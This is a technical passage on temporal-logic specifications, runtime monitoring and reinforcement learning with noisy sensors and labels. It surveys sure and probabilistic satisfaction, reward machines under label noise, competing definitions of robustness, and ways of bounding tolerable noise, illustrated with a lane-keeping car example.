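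Labels can also be random even when perception is perfect. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give each label a probability in each state. For example, a room may contain a certain object on some visits but not on others. Their robot doesn't know these probabilities, but it correctly observes its current state and the current labels. Adding the label to the state is enough for ordinary LTL to apply.

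### When the policy cannot observe the labels

If "safe" depends on the true state, sensor readings alone may not be enough to determine whether a policy has kept to its specification. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies how to find a good policy in this case. It translates the LTL formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks a run's progress by reading its labels. For G ¬A ∧ F B, which means "never visit A and eventually visit B", the automaton has one state for "B not yet visited" and another for "B visited". If the automaton is in state q and the world is in state s, the automaton moves to δ(q, L(s)).

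The world and the automaton together form a larger POMDP with states (s, q). The agent sees neither part, so it maintains a belief over both. It might be 90% sure of its position but only 60% sure that it has already passed through B. Bouton and colleagues look for "success" states, where an agent that could see the state would be able to satisfy the formula with probability 1. They give a reward of 1 for reaching such a state, so an ordinary POMDP solver can maximize the probability of doing so. Finding the best policy is undecidable in general, so they use an approximate solver, SARSOP, which returns upper and lower bounds.

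Bouton and colleagues state that the best expected reward equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. This can fail for safety properties, because staying safe may require seeing the state. Suppose a car must always turn left in one state and right in another. The correct turn keeps it in the same state, and a wrong turn crashes it. If the car cannot tell the states apart and is equally likely to start in either, its first turn is a guess, so the highest probability of satisfying G safe is 0.5. But both are success states, because a car that could see the state would never crash, so the method gives 1.

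Checking a finished memoryless policy is much easier than finding one. The model checker tracks the true state inside the model, even though the policy has no access to it, so it can evaluate the proposition "safe" directly.

### Sets of possible states

A monitor on a real car has only the reading. If the error is at most ε, it can still list the states that the reading allows. A proposition p holds surely at reading o if p is true in every state within ε of o, and possibly if p is true in at least one of them. For the car with ε = 1:

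| Reading o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Surely safe? | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Possibly safe? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With ε = 1, only a reading of 2 guarantees that "safe" holds, and with ε = 2, no reading does. Even with ε = 1, no reading guarantees that the car has crashed, because a reading of 0 can come from position 1.

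The region where p is true, shrunk by ε on every side, contains exactly the readings at which p holds surely. The safe region {1, 2, 3} shrinks to {2}. Fainekos and colleagues shrank regions in the same way for robot motion planning in 2009. They planned a path for a simplified robot, and the real robot could follow that path only to within a known distance. They shrank the regions by that distance before planning, which ensured that the real robot satisfied the original formula whenever the planned path satisfied the stricter version of the formula.

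To extend sure truth from propositions to formulas, one first moves every negation inwards until it stands directly in front of a proposition. The result is called negation normal form. The rules for ∧ and ∨ are the familiar ones, and the temporal operators have their own:

| Formula | Equivalent with the negation moved inwards |
|---|---|
| ¬X φ | X ¬φ |
| ¬G φ | F ¬φ |
| ¬F φ | G ¬φ |
| ¬(φ U ψ) | ¬ψ W (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ) |
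| ¬(φ W ψ) | ¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ) |

The sure version of the formula then has "surely p" in place of each p and "surely not p" in place of each ¬p, with the same operators.

Skipping the first step is dangerous. Suppose "kerb" is true at positions 0 and 4, and the specification is G ¬kerb. Replacing "kerb" with "surely kerb" gives G ¬(surely kerb). With ε = 1, no reading guarantees that "kerb" is true, so every sequence of readings satisfies this formula, including those from a car that has crashed. The correct sure version is G (surely not kerb), which requires a reading of 2 at every step.

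**Soundness.** Suppose that every reading is within ε of the true state. If the readings o₀, o₁, … satisfy the sure version of φ, then the true run s₀, s₁, … satisfies φ. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula and covers all positions in the run at once:

- *Propositions.* If p holds surely at oₜ, then p is true in every state within ε of oₜ, and sₜ is one of those states. The same argument works for ¬p.
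- *And, or.* If the sure version of φ ∨ ψ holds, then so does the sure version of φ or that of ψ. By the induction hypothesis, the true run satisfies φ or ψ accordingly. For φ ∧ ψ, the argument applies to both parts.
- *Until.* If the sure version of φ U ψ holds, then at some step the sure version of ψ holds, and at every earlier step the sure version of φ holds. By the induction hypothesis, ψ and φ hold at the same steps of the true run, so φ U ψ does too. The other temporal operators work in the same way.

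A corresponding result holds for possible truth. If the readings do not satisfy the possible version of φ, the true run does not satisfy φ. A monitor can therefore give one of three verdicts, "surely satisfied", "surely violated" or "undecided". If the specification requires safety now and at the next step, readings of 2, 2 give "surely satisfied", while readings of 2, 1 give "undecided".

### What sure truth misses

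The converse of the soundness result is false. Let x be the car's position. Since x is a whole number, the formula (x ≤ 2) ∨ (x ≥ 3) is always true. At a reading of 2 with ε = 1, the possible positions are 1, 2 and 3. The proposition x ≤ 2 is not sure, because x might be 3, and x ≥ 3 is not sure, because x might be 1 or 2. The sure version of the formula is therefore false, even though the formula is true at all three positions.

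Treating "x ≤ 2 or x ≥ 3" as a single proposition fixes this example, because it holds at all three possible positions. This doesn't work if temporal operators separate the two parts. A parked car always satisfies G(x ≤ 2) ∨ G(x ≥ 3), because its position never changes. But if every reading is 2, we can never be sure that either part holds. Merging the parts gives G(x ≤ 2 ∨ x ≥ 3), which is weaker because a car that moves across the whole road also satisfies it.

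Frick and colleagues accept a similar loss to make controller design practical. They express a formula as inequalities with extra binary variables δ, which can indicate, for instance, which part of an "or" is true. A policy is acceptable if for every disturbance w there is a choice of δ that satisfies the inequalities. Their approximation requires one choice of δ that works for every w. Any policy that meets this stricter condition also meets the original one, but the stricter condition excludes some good policies. For the car, it amounts to choosing between "x ≤ 2" and "x ≥ 3" before knowing the position. General-purpose solvers can handle the resulting problem, whereas the exact version requires harder bilinear optimization for policies that react to disturbances.

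Sure truth at a single reading also ignores everything that came before. The lane-keeping car never crashes under off-by-one noise, yet at a reading of 1 "safe" is not sure. A monitor with memory can do better by tracking the set B of positions consistent with the whole history. After action a and a new reading o′, the set becomes

B′ = {s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and |s′ − o′| ≤ ε}

This is the set-based counterpart of updating a belief. If the car is known to start at 2, B always contains exactly one position because the car's actions are deterministic, and "safe" is sure at every step. If the car is known only to start somewhere between 1 and 3, a first reading of 1 narrows B to {1, 2}. The policy then moves the car right, and the possible positions become {2, 3}, so "safe" is still sure.

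Sure truth has no degrees, so unlike a numerical margin of satisfaction, it doesn't measure how far a position lies inside the safe region. Like a worst-case noise model, it also doesn't account for how likely each position is.

### Probabilities of propositions

If the error rates are known, a monitor can calculate how likely each proposition is. Parac and colleagues define a noisy labelling function, which gives a probability for each proposition at each step instead of a definite label. One way to obtain these probabilities is from a detector with two error rates. Its sensitivity is the probability of an alarm when the proposition is true, and its specificity is the probability of silence when it is false. Bayes' rule then combines these with the prior, which is the probability of the proposition before the detector gives its output:

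P(p | alarm) = sensitivity · prior / (sensitivity · prior + (1 − specificity) · (1 − prior))

Suppose 1% of steps have a hazard, and a detector has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. Of 10,000 steps, 100 have a hazard, and the detector raises an alarm at 95 of them. It also raises a false alarm at 2% of the other 9,900 steps, or 198 times. So the probability of a hazard after an alarm is 95/293, or about 0.32. The detector is silent at 5 steps with a hazard and 9,702 without one, so the probability of a hazard after silence is 5/9,707, or about 0.0005.

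Most alarms are therefore false, even though the detector looks accurate. Parac and colleagues give a similar example of a coffee machine detector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. Only 2 of the 108 cells in their grid have coffee, so a detection is correct with a probability of just 0.65.

The prior depends on the policy, so these probabilities can change when the policy does. If a better policy meets hazards at 0.1% of steps instead of 1%, the probability of a hazard given an alarm from the same detector is 0.045. In the lane example with random off-by-one noise, a uniform prior over the five positions would give "safe" a probability of 0.1 at a reading of 0, 0.9 at 1 and 1 at 2. But the lane-keeping policy never lets the car reach a kerb from position 2, so with the correct prior the probability of "safe" is 1 at every reading.

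### Why the probabilities do not simply multiply

It is tempting to treat each step as a separate draw. If the probability of a hazard is 0.32 after each of three alarms, then the probability of no hazard at all would be (1 − 0.324)³, or 0.31, and the probability of at least one would be 0.69. This is correct if hazards come and go independently and the detector's errors are independent too. If there is a single hazard that is either present throughout or absent throughout, the answer is different:

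| Assumption | Probability of a hazard, given three alarms |
|---|---|
| Hazards and errors are both independent at each step | 0.69 |
| One lasting hazard or none, with independent errors | 0.999 |
| One lasting hazard or none, with one lasting error or none | 0.32 |

In the second case, three separate false alarms in a row are very unlikely, so each alarm makes the others more credible. In the third, whatever caused the first alarm also caused the others. A patch of glare that looks like an obstacle will keep looking like one, so the second and third alarms add no information.

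Multiplying per-step probabilities can also overstate the probability of a hazard when the detector has reported none. If the detector is silent for 1,000 steps and the hazard probability at each step is 0.0005, multiplication gives a probability of about 0.4 that there was a hazard at some point. But if any hazard would have lasted for all 1,000 steps, the correct probability is at most 0.0005, and far lower if the detector's errors are independent.

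The remedy is to keep a belief over everything that persists, including the true state, the sensor's condition and the automaton's progress. Bouton and colleagues use a joint belief over the world and the automaton, which covers persistent states. Adding a noise mode to the state, such as one for a frozen sensor, covers persistent errors. This approach requires a model of how the hazards and errors persist, which a detector's sensitivity and specificity don't provide.

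### Reward machines with noisy propositions

Most experiments on noisy propositions use reward machines. A reward machine is an automaton that reads the labels of a run and gives a reward for each transition. For the task "fetch coffee, then go to the office", it has an initial state, a state for "has coffee" and an accepting state. The policy receives the machine's state as an input. Wrong labels can leave a reward machine, like any automaton that tracks an LTL formula, stuck in the wrong state.

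Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compare three ways of estimating the machine's state:

- *Naive thresholding* treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5, and then runs the machine on the result.
- *Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it at each step as if the label probabilities were independent of earlier ones.
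- *Temporal dependency modelling* predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history, typically with a recurrent neural network.

If Pₜ(σ) is the estimated probability that σ is the set of true propositions at step t, then independent updating calculates the belief b in each machine state u as

bₜ(u) = Σ Pₜ(σ) · bₜ₋₁(u′), summed over all σ and u′ for which σ takes the machine from u′ to u

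This formula multiplies probabilities along the run, so it can produce the error described above. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, and under its belief a certain cell has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Independent updating gives a probability of 0.51 that the robot has gold after two digs there, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't.

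Better label probabilities do not always fix this. Li and colleagues describe a world whose hidden state is equally likely to be A or B and never changes. If the world is in state A, the machine moves to a second state that it cannot leave. If the first observation reveals nothing and the second reveals that the world is in state B, the correct belief in the second machine state is 0.5 after the first observation and 0 after the second. Independent updating cannot move probability out of a state the machine cannot leave, so its belief stays at 0.5 or above. Thresholding cannot represent a belief of 0.5 at all. Of the three methods, only temporal dependency modelling can give the correct belief in every partially observable environment, provided its predictor is good enough.

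Li and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated environments. Besides the gold-mining grid, these were a road with a traffic light, a kitchen with three chores, and a room where a robot car must touch a pillar of the right colour. Outside the gold-mining grid, the detectors were neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels. The agents trained on the true rewards, and the results cover eight runs of each method. The learned behaviour often followed directly from the errors in the belief:

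| Environment | Naive thresholding | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs in a worthless cell, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | does the chores |
| Colour matching | solves the task | solves the task | solves the task |

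Thresholding fails most clearly in the traffic light example. The agent's camera faces forwards, so the agent cannot see the light while reversing through the junction. The probability that the light is red is usually below 0.5, so under thresholding the agent counts as not having run a red light. The agent learns to reverse through the junction because this is faster. With independent updating, which keeps the probability of a violation, the agent learns to face the light and wait.

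In the kitchen, the outcome is reversed. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done before the agent arrives, and the agent cannot tell whether it was until it enters. Independent updating treats each step outside as a new one-in-three chance, so after t steps it computes the probability that the chore was done at some point as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, that is 0.98, and the agent has little reason to go in. Thresholding rounds one in three down to "not done", which may be wrong but sends the agent into the kitchen. Each of these simple methods therefore succeeds only if its errors are harmless in the given task.

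Agents using temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as an agent with the correct labels in all four environments. The method also predicted the machine's state more accurately than the other two methods on 100 test runs in each environment. Agents that relied on memory alone, without the machine's structure, made little progress. However, the predictor needs training data with the correct machine states, and it works only for the machine it was trained on. If a dangerous transition rarely occurs in the data, the predictor may never learn to recognize it.

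### Asking less often and learning the machine

An agent can also reduce repeated counting by consulting its detector less often. Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions*, train a second policy that decides when to query the detector. The agent keeps a belief over what remains of its LTL formula, rather than over machine states. Suppose its instruction is F(a ∧ F b) ∨ F(c ∧ F d), which means "do a and then b, or do c and then d". If the detector reports a with probability 0.8 and c with probability 0.2, the agent believes with probability 0.8 that b alone would now complete the task, and with probability 0.2 that d alone would. In a grid world and a simulated pipe inspection, agents trained this way did better than agents that ignored the uncertainty. But Hatanaka and colleagues still update the belief as if successive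 detections were independent, so querying less often limits the error without removing its cause.

All these methods assume that the correct reward machine or formula is already available. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) instead learn the machine from noisy runs while training the policy. They sample several possible label sequences from the label probabilities in each run, then search for a simple machine that explains most of them. The agent receives noisy labels, but it observes without error whether each episode succeeded or failed.

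The 2024 experiments used an office grid in which the tasks were to fetch coffee, fetch coffee and mail, and visit four locations in order. Detections were correct with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. When only the first sensor needed for the task was noisy (or the first two, for coffee and mail), the learned machines often did about as well as handwritten ones, except at the higher noise levels on the harder tasks. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy and the probability was 0.5, training did not finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.75, below which training time rises rapidly.

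The 2026 version by Parac and colleagues replaces tables with neural-network policies and adds a continuous environment in which the agent must touch moving balls in a given order. They tested detection probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and reported the results as average returns, not as probabilities of satisfying a formula. With noise again only on the first sensors, their method solved every task at every level except the four-location task at 0.8, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An earlier learner that ignores noise did well on the office tasks with perfect labels but much worse with noisy labels.

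Both versions include a test of thresholding in which every sensor is noisy and a detection is correct with probability 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 works because every detection passes it. A threshold of 0.9 rejects every detection, so the agent learns nothing. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the monitor would also ignore every alarm from the hazard detector above, because an alarm raises the probability of a hazard only to 0.32.

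Parac and colleagues update the robot's belief independently at each step, which they acknowledge introduces an error. If the robot stays in the cell where it detected coffee and the detector keeps giving the same output, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. They report that this error had little practical effect in their experiments, whereas it ruined the kitchen task for Li and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, since waiting outside the kitchen directly raises the belief that the chores are done.

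One of their own results does show probability building up over a run. The learned machine outperformed the correct handwritten one in the coffee task when all sensors were noisy. At every step, there was a small probability that the handwritten machine had jumped straight from start to finish, because the detectors might have missed both the coffee and the office. These probabilities added up and could end the episode too early. The learned machine accumulated them more slowly.

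More realistic detectors were harder to handle. Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 1,000 random episodes and used them as sensors. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59 for the decorations the robot must avoid. Agents using either the handwritten machine or a learned one ended up with policies clearly below the best possible.

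With detections correct 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, began to struggle with four, and did far worse with five. If detections are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.51 for three locations and 0.33 for five, even without counting false detections elsewhere. Longer tasks therefore give the learner fewer correctly labelled successes.

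## What it means to stay safe under noise

"Robust to noise" can mean at least five different things, and a policy can be robust in one sense but not another. To compare them, let B(s) be the set of readings possible under the noise in state s, which always includes the accurate one. Let P₀(φ) be the probability that the policy satisfies φ without noise, and let Pmin(φ) be the lowest probability that it satisfies φ under any noise that keeps readings within B(s).

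| Requirement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Action invariance | π(o) = π(s) for every state s the policy can reach without noise and every o in B(s) |
| Sure satisfaction | Every run that some permitted noise can produce satisfies φ |
| Threshold satisfaction | Pmin(φ) ≥ p |
| Bounded change | P₀(φ) − Pmin(φ) ≤ α |
| Noise tolerance | The largest noise bound at which the policy still meets one of the requirements above |

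Sure satisfaction and threshold satisfaction are the two forms of robust satisfaction, because both require the policy to meet the specification. Action invariance and bounded change only compare the policy under noise with the same policy without it.

### Which requirement implies which

An action-invariant policy picks the same action whatever the sensor reads, so the car moves exactly as it would without noise and never reaches a state where invariance could fail. The closed loop is then the noise-free Markov chain, and every formula has the same probability as without noise. Action invariance therefore implies bounded change with α = 0 for all formulas. It also implies sure satisfaction if the policy surely satisfies φ without noise. The policy "always go right" shows why that condition matters, since noise never changes its actions but it still crashes in two steps.

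Invariance is attractive because it doesn't require analyzing what a wrong action would lead to. Gross and colleagues cite certificates of this kind for the video game Pong from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. These guarantee that noise doesn't change the policy's action on any frame it meets, and therefore doesn't change its total reward.

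But safety often requires much less than invariance. Under off-by-one noise, the lane-keeping policy can read position 2 as 1 and go right instead of staying, so it isn't invariant, but it never crashes. If the car could start at any position, only constant policies would be invariant, just as only constant policies are fixed points of the off-by-one kernel. A useful policy has to switch actions somewhere, and its safety depends on whether a mistake there is harmful.

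Sure satisfaction implies threshold satisfaction with p = 1, because a formula that is true on every run has probability 1 under any noise. Threshold satisfaction implies bounded change with α = 1 − p. The permitted readings include accurate ones, so P₀(φ) and the probability of φ under any permitted noise both lie between p and 1, and therefore differ by at most 1 − p.

Conversely, bounded change guarantees safety under noise only if the policy is safe enough without noise, because it implies only that Pmin(φ) ≥ P₀(φ) − α. If a policy is safe with probability 0.995 without noise and loses at most 0.005, it stays safe with probability at least 0.99. But a policy that is already dangerous without noise can satisfy bounded change and remain dangerous. Suppose a policy ignores its sensor and makes one random choice at the start, going right at every step with probability 0.9 and otherwise staying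 put forever. It crashes 90% of the time with or without noise, so its change is zero.

Four policies are enough to refute the remaining implications. The answers are for G safe under off-by-one noise, with p = 0.99 and α = 0.01:

| Policy | Action invariance | Sure satisfaction | Threshold satisfaction | Bounded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Always right | yes | no | no | yes |
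| Coin toss, right with probability 0.9 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Coin toss, right with probability 0.005 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Bounded change comes from Gross and colleagues, who call a policy (ε, α)-robust if no error of up to ε in one chosen feature can change the probability of satisfying a formula by more than α. For an unwanted event such as a collision, they compare P₀ with Pmax instead of Pmin. In their five-position example, the policy never reaches position 2 without noise, but an off-by-one reading at position 1 can send it there with certainty. The probability changes from 0 to 1, so the policy fails for every α below 1. The definition covers every error within the bound. Gross and colleagues consider surviving one particular method of attack a much weaker result, since another method may produce a worse error of the same size.

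Bounded change is still useful because it separates the harm that noise causes from the harm that would occur without it, which helps an engineer decide whether to buy a better sensor or retrain the policy. A safety claim based on bounded change should always state P₀(φ) as well.

### Probability 1 and every possible run

"Safe with probability 1" and "safe on every run" are equivalent for some formulas but not others. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) gives the standard terms. A strategy satisfies a formula surely if every outcome satisfies it, ignoring probabilities and treating the environment as an adversary, and almost surely if the formula holds with probability 1. *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar, 2012) applies the same distinction to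 controllers whose sensors are wrong with known probabilities.

Suppose that, in every state s, worst-case noise can produce any reading in the set B(s), and a random noise kernel Z gives positive probability to exactly those readings. Then, on a finite model, a safety property φ holds with probability 1 under Z if and only if it holds on every run under worst-case noise.

If no run under permitted noise violates φ, then φ has probability 1 under Z, because every run that Z can produce is also a run under permitted noise. Conversely, suppose worst-case noise can produce a run that violates φ. Z gives every permitted reading a positive probability, so the same run is possible in the Markov chain under Z. By the earlier argument about bad prefixes, the probability of φ is below 1. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) notes the same equivalence for safety in games where a controller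 sees only part of the state, and adds that it does not hold for reaching a goal.

The exact error rates don't matter for a claim of perfect safety. Under random off-by-two noise, the lane-keeping policy can crash whether an error of 2 has probability 0.05 or one in a billion. Unbounded noise makes perfect safety very hard to achieve. A Gaussian error can produce any reading in any state, so the policy would have to be safe even if an opponent chose every reading. For such sensors, a threshold over a fixed number of steps is usually the only realistic requirement. The equivalence can also fail when readings are continuous, because a single fatal reading can have probability zero.

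Liveness is different. Let "centre" be true only at position 2. The formula G F centre then requires the car to return to the centre infinitely often. Under random off-by-one noise, the car at position 1 stays there only if its sensor reads 2, which has probability 0.1. The chance of staying for n steps is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, and the same holds at position 3. So G F centre has probability 1. Worst-case noise can make the sensor read 3 at the centre, which sends the car to position 1, and then read 2 forever. The car never returns to the centre, so Pmin(G F centre) = 0, even though both kinds of noise permit the same readings.

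This follows from a general fact about finite Markov chains with fixed probabilities, which *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) uses in its proofs. The run almost surely enters a set of states that it can never leave, and then visits all of them infinitely often. For the car, that set is {1, 2, 3}. *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) proves the related fact that almost every run is fair, meaning that if a state occurs infinitely often, each of its possible next states follows it infinitely often. Worst-case noise doesn't have to be fair, so it can prevent a reading from ever occurring.

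Worst-case noise could also be required to be fair. G F centre would then hold, since the sensor at position 1 would eventually have to read something other than 2. Any safety property that fails without fairness would still fail. *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* considers a property satisfied "within fairness" if every finite beginning of a run can continue in a way that satisfies it, and a bad prefix has no such continuation. For continuous states, where a run may never visit the same state twice, *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (2026) proves that stochastic systems satisfy a topological version of fairness.

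The probabilities do need to stay fixed, or at least not shrink towards zero. Suppose the sensor gets steadily worse, so that at the nth step the car spends at position 1, the probability of reading anything other than 2 is only 1/(n + 1)². Every reading remains possible at every step. But the probability that the car stays at position 1 forever is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) ⋯ = 1/2

so a sensor that is never completely stuck can still strand the car half the time. G safe has no such weakness, since it holds under every sequence of off-by-one readings.

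A policy can also satisfy a specification with probability 1 but not surely when the randomness is in the world rather than the sensor. If the steering fails with probability 0.1 at each step, a car at position 1 with a perfect sensor reaches the centre with probability 1, but a run in which the steering always fails is still possible.

A sensible specification can therefore require safety surely and liveness almost surely. The lane-keeping policy meets this requirement under off-by-one noise, because G safe holds on every run and G F centre holds with probability 1 if the errors are random. For a finished policy, one can check the two parts separately. Finding a policy is harder, because a strategy that guarantees one part may violate the other, and Gaba shows that combining the two can also require more memory. Even without such combinations, Chatterjee and colleagues find that most of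 the decidable problems of finding a controller under random sensor errors are EXPTIME-complete.

### Writing the noise bound into the formula

So far the bound on the noise has been part of the model. It can also go into the formula, using the proposition "within-ε" on state-reading pairs. The obvious way to write "the car is safe as long as the sensor error is at most ε" is

G within-ε → G safe

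This formula is much weaker than it looks, because if the error ever exceeds ε, the left side is false and the implication is true whatever the car does. A car that hits the kerb after readings within ε still satisfies the formula if its sensor fails a year later. The implication is a liveness property, because any finite run can be extended with a later breach that satisfies it.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a football coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. Similarly, if a camera exceeds its error bound only when it faces the sun, a policy trained to satisfy the implication can do so by turning towards the sun. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) rules out assumptions that the system can make false.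 For sensors, this means that the policy shouldn't be able to push the error past its bound, which is a strong condition if accuracy depends on where the car goes.

A better formula uses weak until:

safe W (safe ∧ ¬within-ε)

The car must be safe at every step up to and including the first one at which the error exceeds ε. If the error never exceeds ε, the car must be safe forever. Requiring safety at the step of the first breach is reasonable because a reading affects only the next position, so a bad reading at step 5 cannot cause a crash at step 5.

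The weak-until formula is a safety property, since a crash with no earlier breach refutes it at once. It also implies the plain implication. The difference between the two is large under random off-by-two noise with ε = 1:

| Formula | Probability for lane-keeping | Probability for always right |
|---|---|---|
| G within-1 → G safe | 1 | 1 |
| safe W (safe ∧ ¬within-1) | 1 | 0.145 |

At every position, an error of 2 has a probability of at least 0.05, so a breach eventually happens with probability 1. Every policy then satisfies the implication, including one that drives into the kerb. "Always right" satisfies the second formula only if a breach happens before the crash. The probability of a breach is 0.1 at position 2 and 0.05 at position 3, so the probability of a breach before the crash is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145.

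The conditional probability P(G safe | G within-1) is undefined for infinite runs here, because the condition has probability zero. It is defined over a fixed number of steps, but it ignores every run with a breach, including those in which the car crashed before the breach.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes a test for whether a trained policy satisfies a specification vacuously, without triggering one of its requirements. In a grid world, an agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and satisfy G(act → F reset), which requires a reset after any visit to an activation square. One route visits the square and then resets, and another avoids the square. Both take eight moves and earn the same reward, but only the first triggers the reset requirement. The audit replaces the part of the specification being tested with a stricter condition, here by making "reset" impossible,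 and checks which successful runs would still satisfy the specification. The vacuity score is the fraction of successful runs that would.

The test replaces "safe" with "false" in G within-1 → G safe, so a run still succeeds if it breaches the within-1 assumption. Over 50 readings of the off-by-two sensor, at least 92% of runs contain such a breach. Every policy therefore scores at least 0.92 because of the specification and the sensor. Bacchiani defines the environmental floor as the lowest score that sufficiently successful policies can reach. It separates emptiness that the environment forces from emptiness that results from the learner's behavior.

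The weak-until formula guarantees nothing after the first breach. Often a policy can do better. Bloem and colleagues describe a property called k-resilience, in which a system keeps its guarantees despite up to k violations of its assumptions between sufficiently long periods without any. Suppose the car's sensor is normally exact but occasionally errs by up to 2. One wrong reading at position 2 can move the car to 1 or 3, and the next exact reading brings it back. The lane-keeping policy therefore survives any number of wrong readings as long as no two come in a row. In a formula, this is

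safe W (safe ∧ ¬within-0 ∧ X(safe ∧ ¬within-0))

where "within-0" means that the reading is exact. Safety now lasts up to and including the second of two consecutive errors. If the sensor is off by 1 between the larger errors, this argument fails, because the car may already be at position 1 when it reads 3.

Bloem and colleagues also discuss the requirement that small violations of the assumption cause only small violations of the guarantee. Expressing this requirement takes formulas with degrees of truth.

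### The largest tolerable noise

One can also fix the requirement and ask how much noise the policy tolerates, instead of fixing the noise and checking the policy. Under worst-case noise, the largest whole-number ε that the lane-keeping policy tolerates is 1 for G safe but 0 for both action invariance and sure satisfaction of G F centre, so a tolerance is meaningful only when stated with its requirement.

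Robustness also depends on how the noise grows, because there is usually no single largest set of harmless errors. The car is safe with arbitrary readings at position 2 if the sensor errs by at most 1 at positions 1 and 3. It is also safe with arbitrary readings at positions 1 and 3 if readings at position 2 are always exact, because the car then never goes to 1 or 3. But if readings can be arbitrary at all three positions, the car can crash. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* similarly finds that, for assumptions in general, there may be no unique weakest one that suffices. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing one number that controls the size of the noise.

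If increasing a noise parameter only adds possible errors, the worst case can't improve, and one can search efficiently for the largest safe value. This holds for ε, because a bound of 2 permits every error that a bound of 1 permits. It doesn't hold for the size of a constant error. Suppose a policy goes right at readings 0 to 3 and stays at 4. If the sensor always reads 2 too high, a car that starts at position 2 reads 4 and stays there safely. With a perfect sensor, the car drives right until it crashes. Testing only the largest expected error, here 2, would miss this crash.

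Proving a tolerance is difficult for large neural-network controllers, and some researchers look for failures instead. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) searches for changes to a simulator's parameters, such as how sharply a car turns, that make a trained controller violate its safety specification. The search avoids impractically large changes, which offer designers little insight. If a change causes a failure, the tolerance is smaller than that change, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

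Kraske and colleagues compute the largest change δ in the probabilities of a known noise kernel for which the policy's expected reward is guaranteed to drop by no more than a chosen amount Δ. Since a larger δ permits more kernels, they can find this tolerance by bisection. They test the middle of the interval from 0 to 1, keep the half that contains the limit, and repeat. Reaching their usual precision of 10⁻⁷ takes 24 halvings.

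Their requirement concerns rewards, but it can express bounded change for safety over a fixed number of steps. If the car receives a reward of −1 when it first hits a kerb, with no other rewards and no discounting, its expected total reward is minus the probability of a crash. Allowing that reward to fall by up to Δ therefore allows the crash probability to rise by up to Δ. The method requires discounting over endless runs, so it doesn't apply directly to P(G safe).

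Suppose the lane-keeping car has random off-by-two noise, and its probability of crashing within two steps, normally 0.015, may rise to 0.05. To crash that quickly, the car must leave the centre at the first step and misread by 2 at the second. The first has a probability of 0.3, which the worst permitted kernel raises to 0.3 + δ. The second has a probability of 0.05, which becomes 0.05 + δ. The worst crash probability is therefore (0.3 + δ)(0.05 + δ), and bisection proceeds as follows:

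| δ | Worst crash probability | Within the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.440 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.165 | no |
| 0.125 | 0.074 | no |
| 0.0625 | 0.041 | yes |
| 0.09375 | 0.057 | no |

The search converges to δ ≈ 0.081.

If the known kernel is the off-by-one kernel instead, the answer is δ = 1, the largest possible value, because no δ can introduce off-by-two errors. A δ of 1 therefore means that the policy tolerates any mixture of the errors already in the known kernel, but it may not tolerate other errors.

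Finding the worst kernel for a given δ is difficult, and the two variants of noise need different methods. If the noise probabilities can change at each step, they could in principle depend on the entire history, which would make the problem infinite. Kraske and colleagues prove that the worst case is no worse under such noise than under noise that depends only on the true state and the policy's current memory node. This leaves a finite chain in which some probabilities are only known to lie in an interval. They also split each step into a state transition and an observation, because a single interval covering both would allow the worst-case noise to alter the state transitions too.

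If the noise must be fixed once, the same unknown probability appears in many places in the chain and must have the same value everywhere. Kraske and colleagues treat these probabilities as parameters and use Storm to find their worst-case values.

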